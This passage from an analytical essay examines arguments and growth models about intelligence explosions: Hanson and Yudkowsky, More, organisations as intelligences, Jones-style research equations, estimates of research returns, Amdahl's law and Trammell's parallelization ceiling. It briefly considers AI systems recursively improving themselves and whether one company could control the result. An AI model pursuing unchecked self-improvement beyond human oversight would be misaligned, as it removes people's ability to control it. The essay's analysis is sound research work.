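He expected the explosion partly because an AI system could use its gains to improve its own software and run on more chips. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to give researchers bigger brains or faster neurons. This difference is a good reason to expect a higher k for AI than for Engelbart's team, but it does not show that k would be above 1.

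### Progress that comes from elsewhere

Hanson thought that a self-improving AI would face the same problem as Engelbart. He argued that progress in any one place depends mostly on advances made elsewhere, so a project working in isolation would lose most of what it needs to improve. He restated this view in *How Different AGI Software*, after AI programs had made rapid progress at the board game Go. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big difference to a single product, but he thought large jumps were rare and that most innovation came from many small improvements discovered through detailed practice.

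Yudkowsky did not dispute that human researchers depend on work done elsewhere. He had used this fact to explain why Engelbart could not have won, and why the leading country does not keep pulling further ahead even though knowledge helps people discover more knowledge. Discoveries cross borders, so other countries benefit too. But he thought an AI system might escape this dependence. A company that relies on millions of engineers elsewhere cannot speed them all up by improving its own tools. If it could replace their work with its own AI system, its improvements would apply to almost everything it needed.

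The disagreement therefore comes down to how much of the relevant research a single project could do for itself. That depends partly on technical capability, but also on how the field shares its results.

Suppose ten equal laboratories do all the research in a field, and each new tool leads to further gains 1.5 times as large when all ten adopt it. The field then has a k of 1.5, and progress accelerates. If every laboratory instead keeps its tools secret, each new tool helps only a tenth of the researchers. If the further gains are proportional to the number of people using the tool, k falls to 0.15. Each laboratory's improvements then add up to less than 1.2 times the first one, and no explosion follows. The researchers and computers are the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely organisational.

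The example uses invented numbers and ignores duplicated work, but it is still a problem for the strong claim. Sharing could affect whether an explosion happens as well as when. The problem is smaller if one laboratory can do nearly all the research itself, because it loses little by working alone.

Ordinary bad management could have a similar effect if k were close to 1. Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way. If such obstacles reduced k by 10%, a k of 1.05 would fall to about 0.95, and the improvements would die out. A k of 2 would fall to 1.8, which would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

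Hanson also considered who would benefit, and listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead of its rivals. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap because competitors can copy the leader, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. He believed that farming and industry had spread their benefits more evenly than earlier transitions had, mainly because information had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added how quickly a competitor can turn its output into new resources for itself. Openness that could speed up a whole field would therefore also make it harder for one member to control the result.

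### More's case for dependence on other people

The philosopher Max More had made a broader argument against the idea that a lone mind could quickly pull ahead of everyone else, in a comment on Vinge's ideas that Hanson (1998) invited for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He had no doubt that people would eventually build AI as intelligent as themselves. He questioned whether far more intelligent machines would soon follow, and whether they would transform the world within weeks if they did.

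More argued that a machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get help from slower minds. People can also make up for slower thinking by dividing a problem among a community of researchers. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone dramatically cleverer. He saw no reason why AI systems should do better unless they had fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

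His doubts about the effect on the world were more economic. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. More gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades. He thought productivity had begun to rise noticeably only in the few years before he wrote, as companies reorganised their work to take advantage of the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that change would speed up a great deal but remain continuous.

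Vinge was not persuaded and still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. But he also sketched a future in which human-level AI never arrives because people cannot manage large computer systems. In this scenario, software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness. Every attempt to build something bigger and more complex fails. Vinge considered this the most plausible obstacle he could think of, but did not claim that it was a true law.

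More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weak, because they cannot edit their own brains or copy themselves, and an AI system might be able to do both. He also conceded that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements. He thought of this as an alternative to a lone superintelligence, but it now looks like the more natural case, because a company that can run one AI researcher can run many copies, perhaps millions.

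His point about experiments is much stronger. More minds do not shorten an experiment that has to run for three months. AI research needs fewer outside collaborators than most sciences because most of its experiments run on the laboratory's own computers, but the results still take time. The example of office computers mainly shows how quickly the wider economy uses a new technology. An intelligence explosion could be well under way inside one company while other businesses were still working out how to use the previous year's model.

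### Organisations as intelligences that already improve themselves

If a mind depends heavily on the organisation around it, the organisation may be what becomes more intelligent. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes this argument by applying the usual reasoning about superintelligence to companies and governments. Economists already model organisations as having preferences. Many organisations are far better than any individual at achieving their goals, and they try to improve further by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. On this view, self-improving superhuman intelligences already exist, and the ones to worry about are those whose goals are very unlike people's.

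The post quotes objections from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded. Muehlhauser defined a superhuman intelligence as one at least as good as people at nearly every human skill. He argued that organisations fail this test because they are good at some things and poor at others. An oil company can drill wells but is unlikely to compose good music. Organisations also consist of people, so they inherit people's irrationality and are limited by brains that have to fit inside skulls. The post argues in response that only the skills an organisation needs for its own goals should count, and that its computers free it from the limit of skull size.

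One reader objected that organisations face diminishing returns, gaining less from each addition as they grow. Another answered that organisations rule the world anyway. A third noted that diminishing returns do not rule out exponential growth, since returns to research had probably been falling throughout the twentieth century, a period of extraordinary progress.

A reader in the 2008 debate had taken the idea further by treating all of civilisation as a single mind. The reader suggested that Engelbart's project had succeeded because people now used computers and the internet to design better computers, and that the resulting explosion was already happening. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity was exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but said the important question was whether one AI system could do the same relative to human society.

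Organisations may well be intelligent, but that does not make them examples of an intelligence explosion. Companies have existed for centuries, and their growth has been closer to the steady kind that Yudkowsky represented with a k of about 1. A company can change its procedures, staff and computers, but it cannot rewrite its employees' minds, and it has to train each new employee separately. An AI system could pass an improvement on to all its copies at once. An organisation made up mostly of AI systems would have this advantage too, so the argument for organisations fits the AI companies of the near future better than companies of the past.

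### Whether the next leap will be social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that groups, rather than single minds, produce intelligence explosions. They use the term broadly, for any great leap in what intelligent beings can do, and claim that every earlier leap came from a new kind of social unit and not from better individual brains. They think the familiar picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

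Their first example is primates, whose intelligence, they write, increased with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that could do more than any of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the accounts of a grain store without knowing what the system did for the wider economy.

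Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step. Language models learn from society's accumulated writing, and AI agents can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine their results. They argue that even a single reasoning model works through a kind of internal debate. They expect progress to come from hundreds of billions of agents working with eight billion people, and they want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge or a lawyer does, whoever fills the role.

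The history supports the conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. The research on primates links larger groups to larger brains, so in that case individual brains improved alongside social life. Language also needed brains that could learn it, and a larger group of chimpanzees would not have invented writing. The later examples, states and bureaucracies, fit the argument better because the people who built them had much the same brains as their ancestors.

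But those people could not redesign their brains, so any large improvement had to come from tools, knowledge or better ways of working together. The past therefore cannot show which approach would contribute more if both were possible. AI developers can improve both individual models and the way models work together, and a better model might need less help from others.

Even if Evans and colleagues are right that powerful AI will consist of well-organised societies of agents, it would not follow that the way people organise their research matters to an intelligence explosion. Only the organisation of the agents would have been shown to be important. If the rules for dividing work among agents are part of a program, they count as technical capability by the copying test, which is compatible with the weak claim.

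Human organisation would still matter in two ways. People have to discover how to organise the agents, which a well-run field might do sooner. People might also remain part of these societies, as Evans and colleagues expect, in which case the agents would have to wait for human decisions. But the essay gives little reason to think that AI research will continue to need people. It argues for keeping them involved mainly as a means of control, comparing AI governance to the separation of powers in the US constitution and saying that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

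The contrast between single minds and groups is also less sharp than either side suggests. If a company ran a million copies of one model in its own data centres, Evans and colleagues could call them a society, and Yudkowsky could call them a single improving system, since he chose the word "agency" in 2013 to cover well-coordinated groups as well as individuals. Both descriptions are compatible with the same k and the same date for an explosion. How the copies are organised still matters for control, because a million agents that take orders from one company do not provide the checks and balances that Evans and colleagues want.

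## Growth models: what adding researchers does to the rate of progress

Yudkowsky's k measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to, but it leaves out how long the improvements take and how many researchers are working on them. Economists have a model of research that includes both, with a separate number for how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. The model can therefore show how better or worse organisation would affect an intelligence explosion.

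### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which examines how later writers adapted it to AI, gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the number of researchers. The other three letters are constants:

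- **δ (delta)** is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ (lambda)**, the duplication exponent, is how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast, because they repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating.
- **β (beta)**, the difficulty exponent, is how quickly further advances become harder to find as technology improves.

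Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate halves by the time technology is four times as good. Progress continues, but at a falling percentage rate. Steady growth needs more and more researchers. Jones suggested that they had come from population growth, which technology had made possible.

### When AI systems do the research

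In the AI version of the model, A stands for computational efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of compute can do. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, the size of the workforce is L = C·A. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency now affects its own growth in two opposite ways. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce gets 2^λ times as much done, but the next doubling is 2^β times as hard. If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. These times shrink by a constant ratio, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the model, A therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If λ equals β, every doubling takes the same time, and if λ is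 less than β, each one takes longer than the last.

No real process would reach the singular point, so the model matters for the acceleration before it. In the equation, each improvement also takes effect immediately, although real AI systems take time to train.

Progress can accelerate without a singular point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example dA/dt = A log A, in which A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times. This could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. The acceleration would then come from sharing. The paper treats this as a narrow case, because duplicated work or harder problems could easily cancel the benefit.

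The paper also notes that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers rises sharply but their intelligence stays the same. It treats the result as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### What organisation changes in the model

Suppose A and C are both 1 at the start, δ is 0.5 a year, λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. The equation becomes dA/dt = 0.5 A^1.2, and its solution after t years is

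A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−5)

After ten years the bracket is zero and A is infinite. The first doubling takes about 1.3 years, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. In general, when λ is greater than β, A becomes infinite after 1/(δ C^λ (λ − β)) years.

The table shows the level of technology with these values, with δ doubled, and with λ lowered to 0.4.

| Years from the start | Original values | δ doubled to 1 | λ lowered to 0.4 |
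|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 13 | 3,125 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 3,125 | Past the singular point | 29 |
| 9 | 100,000 | Past the singular point | 41 |
| 20 | Past the singular point | Past the singular point | 1,024 |

Doubling δ brings the singular point forward from ten years to five. Lowering λ to 0.4 removes it, because λ is then below β and each doubling of technology takes 7% longer than the last. Technology still improves a thousandfold in twenty years, but by then its percentage growth rate has halved.

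Organisation can affect either constant. A fault that wastes the same share of everyone's time, however many researchers there are, lowers δ. If slow approvals reduce every researcher's output by a tenth, the singular point moves from 10 years to about 11. A fault that gets worse as the workforce grows, such as researchers repeating each other's experiments, lowers λ. Cutting λ to 0.6 delays the singular point to 20 years, and cutting it to 0.5 or less prevents it.

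In this model, the strong claim is wrong about timing. If organisation can move λ from one side of β to the other, the claim is also wrong about whether an explosion happens. Four times as much compute brings the original singular point forward to 3.8 years, but no fixed amount of compute creates one when λ is below β.

Some kinds of bad organisation look less serious in this model than they did with k. A 10% loss from poor management could push k below 1 and end the process, because k is calculated as if the lost gain were never recovered. In the growth model the same loss only causes a delay, because researchers keep working until they reach the full gain.

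Secrecy can similarly delay an explosion by decades without preventing it, provided that each laboratory can do all the necessary research alone. Suppose ten equal laboratories each have a tenth of the compute, and none shares its results. Each has to make every discovery for itself and reaches its singular point after about 50 years. If they pooled their compute and discoveries, they would reach it after ten.

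The equation doesn't represent who owns the computers, so the model bears on whether and when an explosion happens but not on who controls it.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers usually combine λ and β into one number, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the worked example, r is 1.4, and lowering λ reduces it to 0.8.

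Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold for accelerating progress with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, progress slows, with the three doublings taking 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, progress accelerates, with the doublings taking 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

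Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing substantially.

When technology has improved at a steady rate, we can estimate r by dividing that rate by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while staff numbers at the leading companies multiply by about 2.4. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

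Other researchers have made similar calculations. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Forethought reports, measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers several areas of AI, while *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision. The table includes their central estimates and ranges, some of which come from a comparison by Tadepalli. The last column shows the percentage by which λ would have to fall to bring r down to 1 if β stayed the same.

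| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Fall in λ that brings r to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 47% |
| Computer vision | Forethought, from Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 29% |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21% |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 17% |
| Cost of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7% |
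| Computer chess | Forethought, from Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Already below 1 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The measurements are also poor. The computer vision figure that Forethought reports is for the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Staff counts include non-researchers and omit AI agents, which do a growing share of the work.

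The bigger difficulty for the question of organisation is that the estimates come from human research, while λ in the AI version of the model describes AI researchers. The historical r already includes whatever human teams lost through duplicated experiments, secrecy or poor management. The data also give only the ratio of λ to β, so they can't show how much of a low r comes from bad organisation and how much from hard problems.

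AI researchers might have a higher λ than people because copies of a model can share what they learn easily, or a lower one because a million copies of the same model may well think of the same experiment. A 7% fall in λ would push Tadepalli's central estimate below the threshold, while the central estimate for language models could stay above it after a fall of nearly half. The way AI researchers divide their work could decide whether there is an explosion if the true r is close to 1, but would mostly affect the date if r is close to 2.

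### Loops that run through hardware and the economy

Growth can become explosive even if software does not pass the threshold on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help one another, in an economy where higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

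In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a version of the condition in which the strengths of the loops are added together and the total must exceed 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fall short by itself, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1. They leave the economic loops out of their main calculation, partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

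Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, a badly organised software effort is more likely to delay an explosion until better or more plentiful chips make up the difference than to prevent it. Organisation would then affect when an explosion happens more than whether it does.

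### Whether enough novices can replace one leading researcher

The standard equation counts researchers regardless of their ability. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. A low λ does not solve the problem, because the number of students required is larger but still finite. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

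The objection points to a limit on what organisation can achieve. If nobody in a group can work out which experiment to try next, dividing the work differently may not help. To that extent, the objection supports the view that capability comes first.

Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. The tasks complement one another, so doing much more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and an explosion through software alone requires both returns to be above 1.

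If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks it can't do limit research output. Suppose half the tasks are automated with unlimited AI labour, and people move to the other half. Research output then at most doubles if the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and rises at most about sixfold with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as a baseline. If 90% of tasks are automated, the limits are tenfold and about 370-fold respectively.

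If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more of the tasks, but the same compute is spread across them, so each task gets less. Greater efficiency adds AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones. Without it, the number of AI researchers stays the same while the problems get harder.

Efficiency is relatively easy to measure, but capability is harder because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates capability from each model's time horizon, as calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling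 of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are 1.07, as shown in the table. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The opposite happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%.

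An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this share depends on the chosen ranges and is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations. One weakness of the capability estimate is that it assumes the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. For example, choosing a promising research direction might take a good researcher an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

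The model also answers the objection only partly. Tadepalli acknowledges that quantity can still replace quality within a single task, though this is more believable for one task than for research as a whole.

Organisation plays much the same role as in the simpler model. Both returns are proportional to λ, so worse duplication among researchers lowers both. The number of human researchers appears in neither condition. A company with more people, or better-organised people, would progress faster while people still did some of the tasks, but this alone would not determine whether progress eventually accelerated.

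### Research that still needs people

Cunningham and colleagues argue that fully automating AI research is not enough for an explosion, contrary to a view they trace to Good. In their models, fully automated research still slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

Growth models also show how an acceleration could begin and then stall. AI agents may be good at some parts of research but lack what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. A shortage of people with good judgement would then limit progress, however many agents there were. How a company uses those people would affect how fast research moves, since an agent that needs a decision has to wait for someone to make it.

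If AI systems have uneven skills, they could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process fell to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other process too.

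One estimate of how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. By this estimate, raising the score by one point through better algorithms requires making them about 15% more efficient. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled, so the estimate puts the returns to research at about 1, meaning that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. A gain of one point therefore needs about 15% more research effort. The acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI useful enough to increase research effort by at least that much.

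So far it has not. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

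Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and research also depends on things other than labour. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest models may contribute more per point. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself during that period, but it does not rule out acceleration soon afterwards.

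It also treats research effort as a single quantity, so it cannot separate the effect of better models from that of better ways of using them. If engineers became more productive because their company reorganised its work around AI agents, that gain would also count towards the 9%. Part of the distance to the threshold could therefore depend on how research is organised.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

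The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these growth assumptions are much too ambitious. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he considers the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

The main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easiest fish first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Research on crop yields and computer chips has also become less productive.

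Thorstad argues that this difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI systems cannot remove it. Better organisation cannot remove it either, because a well-run team can avoid duplicating work but will still find each new discovery harder to make. This is a good reason to treat β as mostly outside anyone's control and to look for the effects of organisation in δ and λ.

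Thorstad adds three practical obstacles. A single process that nobody can speed up may hold back all the others. Chips depend on energy, money and the laws of physics. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

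Thorstad also argues that fast growth at one moment is weak evidence of fast growth later. David Chalmers had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

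The growth models already allow for some of these objections. The equation includes β to account for diminishing returns, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion include them. The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. Slow growth in intelligence is also less of a problem for a model of efficiency, in which AI researchers become more numerous without necessarily becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli's objection about novices then matters more, because the model depends on greater numbers making up for a lack of ability.

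Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's recent central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Thorstad doubts that r will stay at those levels, and at the lower end of the range it would have to do so through more doublings. With an r of 1.2, even if no work is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes only 11% less time than the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast only after about 20 doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency. With an r of 1.9, it takes about seven doublings, or a gain of roughly 130-fold. A 130-fold gain is much easier to believe than a millionfold one, given that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year.

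The two sides are also arguing about different amounts of growth. Thorstad argues against the prediction that AI systems will become vastly more intelligent than any person. Chan and colleagues count much less growth than that as an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is also more limited. They think it about 60% likely that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The existing estimates make a burst of that size plausible, but they are much weaker evidence for growth that continues through many more orders of magnitude, because r could fall below 1 at any point.

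## Limits on timing: serial work, coordination and computing power

In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from ten to twenty or from one million to two million. The equation also assumes that improvements take effect immediately and that experiments need no compute of their own. In real research, some steps must wait for others, large groups are hard to coordinate, and experiments use up compute. A forecast could therefore use the correct value of r and still get the date of an intelligence explosion wrong.

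### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that can't be divided limits the benefit of adding processors. The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and any number of workers could share 90 of those hours. A hundred workers would finish the shared part in 0.9 hours, so the whole job would take 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster. No number of workers could make it more than 10 times faster, because the other 10 hours would remain.

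If a share f of the work can be split equally among n workers, the job gets done 1/(1 − f + f/n) times as fast as it would with one worker.

| Workers | Speed-up if 90% of the work divides | Speed-up if 99% divides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 10 | Just under 100 |

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science, where f is the share of scientific work that AI can speed up and n is the factor by which AI speeds it up. If AI speeds up 40% of the work by a factor of 90, the work as a whole gets done only about 65% faster.

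A well-known reply to Amdahl, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes to a 1988 paper by John Gustafson, is that people with more processors often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. In the example, a hundred workers could keep the 100-hour schedule and spend 90 of those hours working in parallel. They would then do about 90 times as much work as one person could.

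An AI company could use a larger workforce to try to finish its next model sooner, in which case Amdahl's limit applies. Or it could keep the same schedule and test far more ideas, which might make the next model much better.

Amdahl's law also treats f, the share of work that can be done in parallel, as fixed, but better tools can change it. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers try many changes at once instead of one after another. Raising f from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100, whereas hiring more people while f stays at 90% cannot raise the speed-up above 10.

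### A ceiling on useful researchers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) builds this idea into the growth model. He starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by building a second factory just like the first. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a second copy of the same paper is nearly worthless.

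Extra researchers are therefore useful only if someone can find different work for them and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". At any moment, this technology sets a ceiling on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply. Effective research can't exceed that ceiling or the research effort available, whichever is lower.

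Suppose a company can run a million AI researchers but can find separate, useful work for only 10,000 of them at a time. Its effective workforce is 10,000, and would still be 10,000 if it ran two million. If the company found a better way to divide the work, so that it could use 20,000 researchers at a time, its effective workforce would double with no additional chips.

What happens to an intelligence explosion then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

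- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce. It never gets in the way, and the standard model's conclusions stand.
- The ceiling rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

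In the earlier worked example, with a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, each doubling of technology doubles the AI workforce, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the ceiling is the tighter limit and rises by only 80% with each doubling of technology, the next doubling takes 6% less time. If the ceiling rises by about 64%, every doubling takes the same time, so the acceleration stops.

So in this model, an explosion through software still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little about the ceiling from historical growth rates. Chan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own forecast. Economists have checked these growth models against economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be much faster.

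*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a fast-growing AI workforce could produce more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in a decade. The calculation keeps λ at 0.75 however large the workforce becomes. The paper also mentions that AI researchers might take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder to share out for researchers added later. In that case, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and the decade would produce less progress.

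### Why AI research does not divide freely

Trammell shows that adding chips could not let a company run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's storage, holding them all would take a structure too wide for light to have crossed since the Big Bang. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and a good choice depends on the results of earlier ones.

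One of the two bottlenecks Trammell identifies is that experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. In a training run, each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs a technical advance, such as faster chips, to get through one long chain of steps sooner. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems, including some in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making, are sequential by nature, so more processors working in parallel cannot solve them efficiently.

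The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their work.

AI researchers may find coordination much easier than people do. A new copy of a model can start with everything an existing copy knows, while a new employee needs years of education and then weeks or months to learn the project. Copies can also share code and records of experiments in a form they can all use immediately. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling a lot in one step. But if the number of AI researchers keeps multiplying, it will eventually reach the new ceiling too.

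A drawback of using copies is that they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can train copies to differ from one another more than people do.

AI researchers would also be unlikely to leave and start a competing company. Trammell notes that in some growth models this would speed up progress a great deal. It would also affect control, because people who change jobs take ideas with them, and a company whose researchers never leave could keep its lead for longer.

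### Coordination as a technology

If parallelization technology can limit progress, then coordination is something researchers can invent and improve. Trammell's example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more compute at once. A rival could copy the software, so it counts as technical capability.

Older kinds of coordination are harder to classify. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Trammell described the internet, language and writing as earlier inventions that made collaboration easier. The seminars that kept British computer builders in touch in the 1940s served the same purpose, but a laboratory would have had to persuade its rivals to attend and could not have gained the benefits by copying a file.

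Trammell also suggested in the conversation that larger AI minds could reduce the need for coordination. Four employees have to explain their work to one another, but a single mind four times as large could hold the whole problem at once. If so, greater capability would substitute for better organisation.

All this is compatible with the weak claim but is a problem for the strong one. When the ceiling is the tighter limit, an explosion comes sooner with better coordination but not with more AI researchers, so two companies with equally good models and the same chips could reach it years apart.

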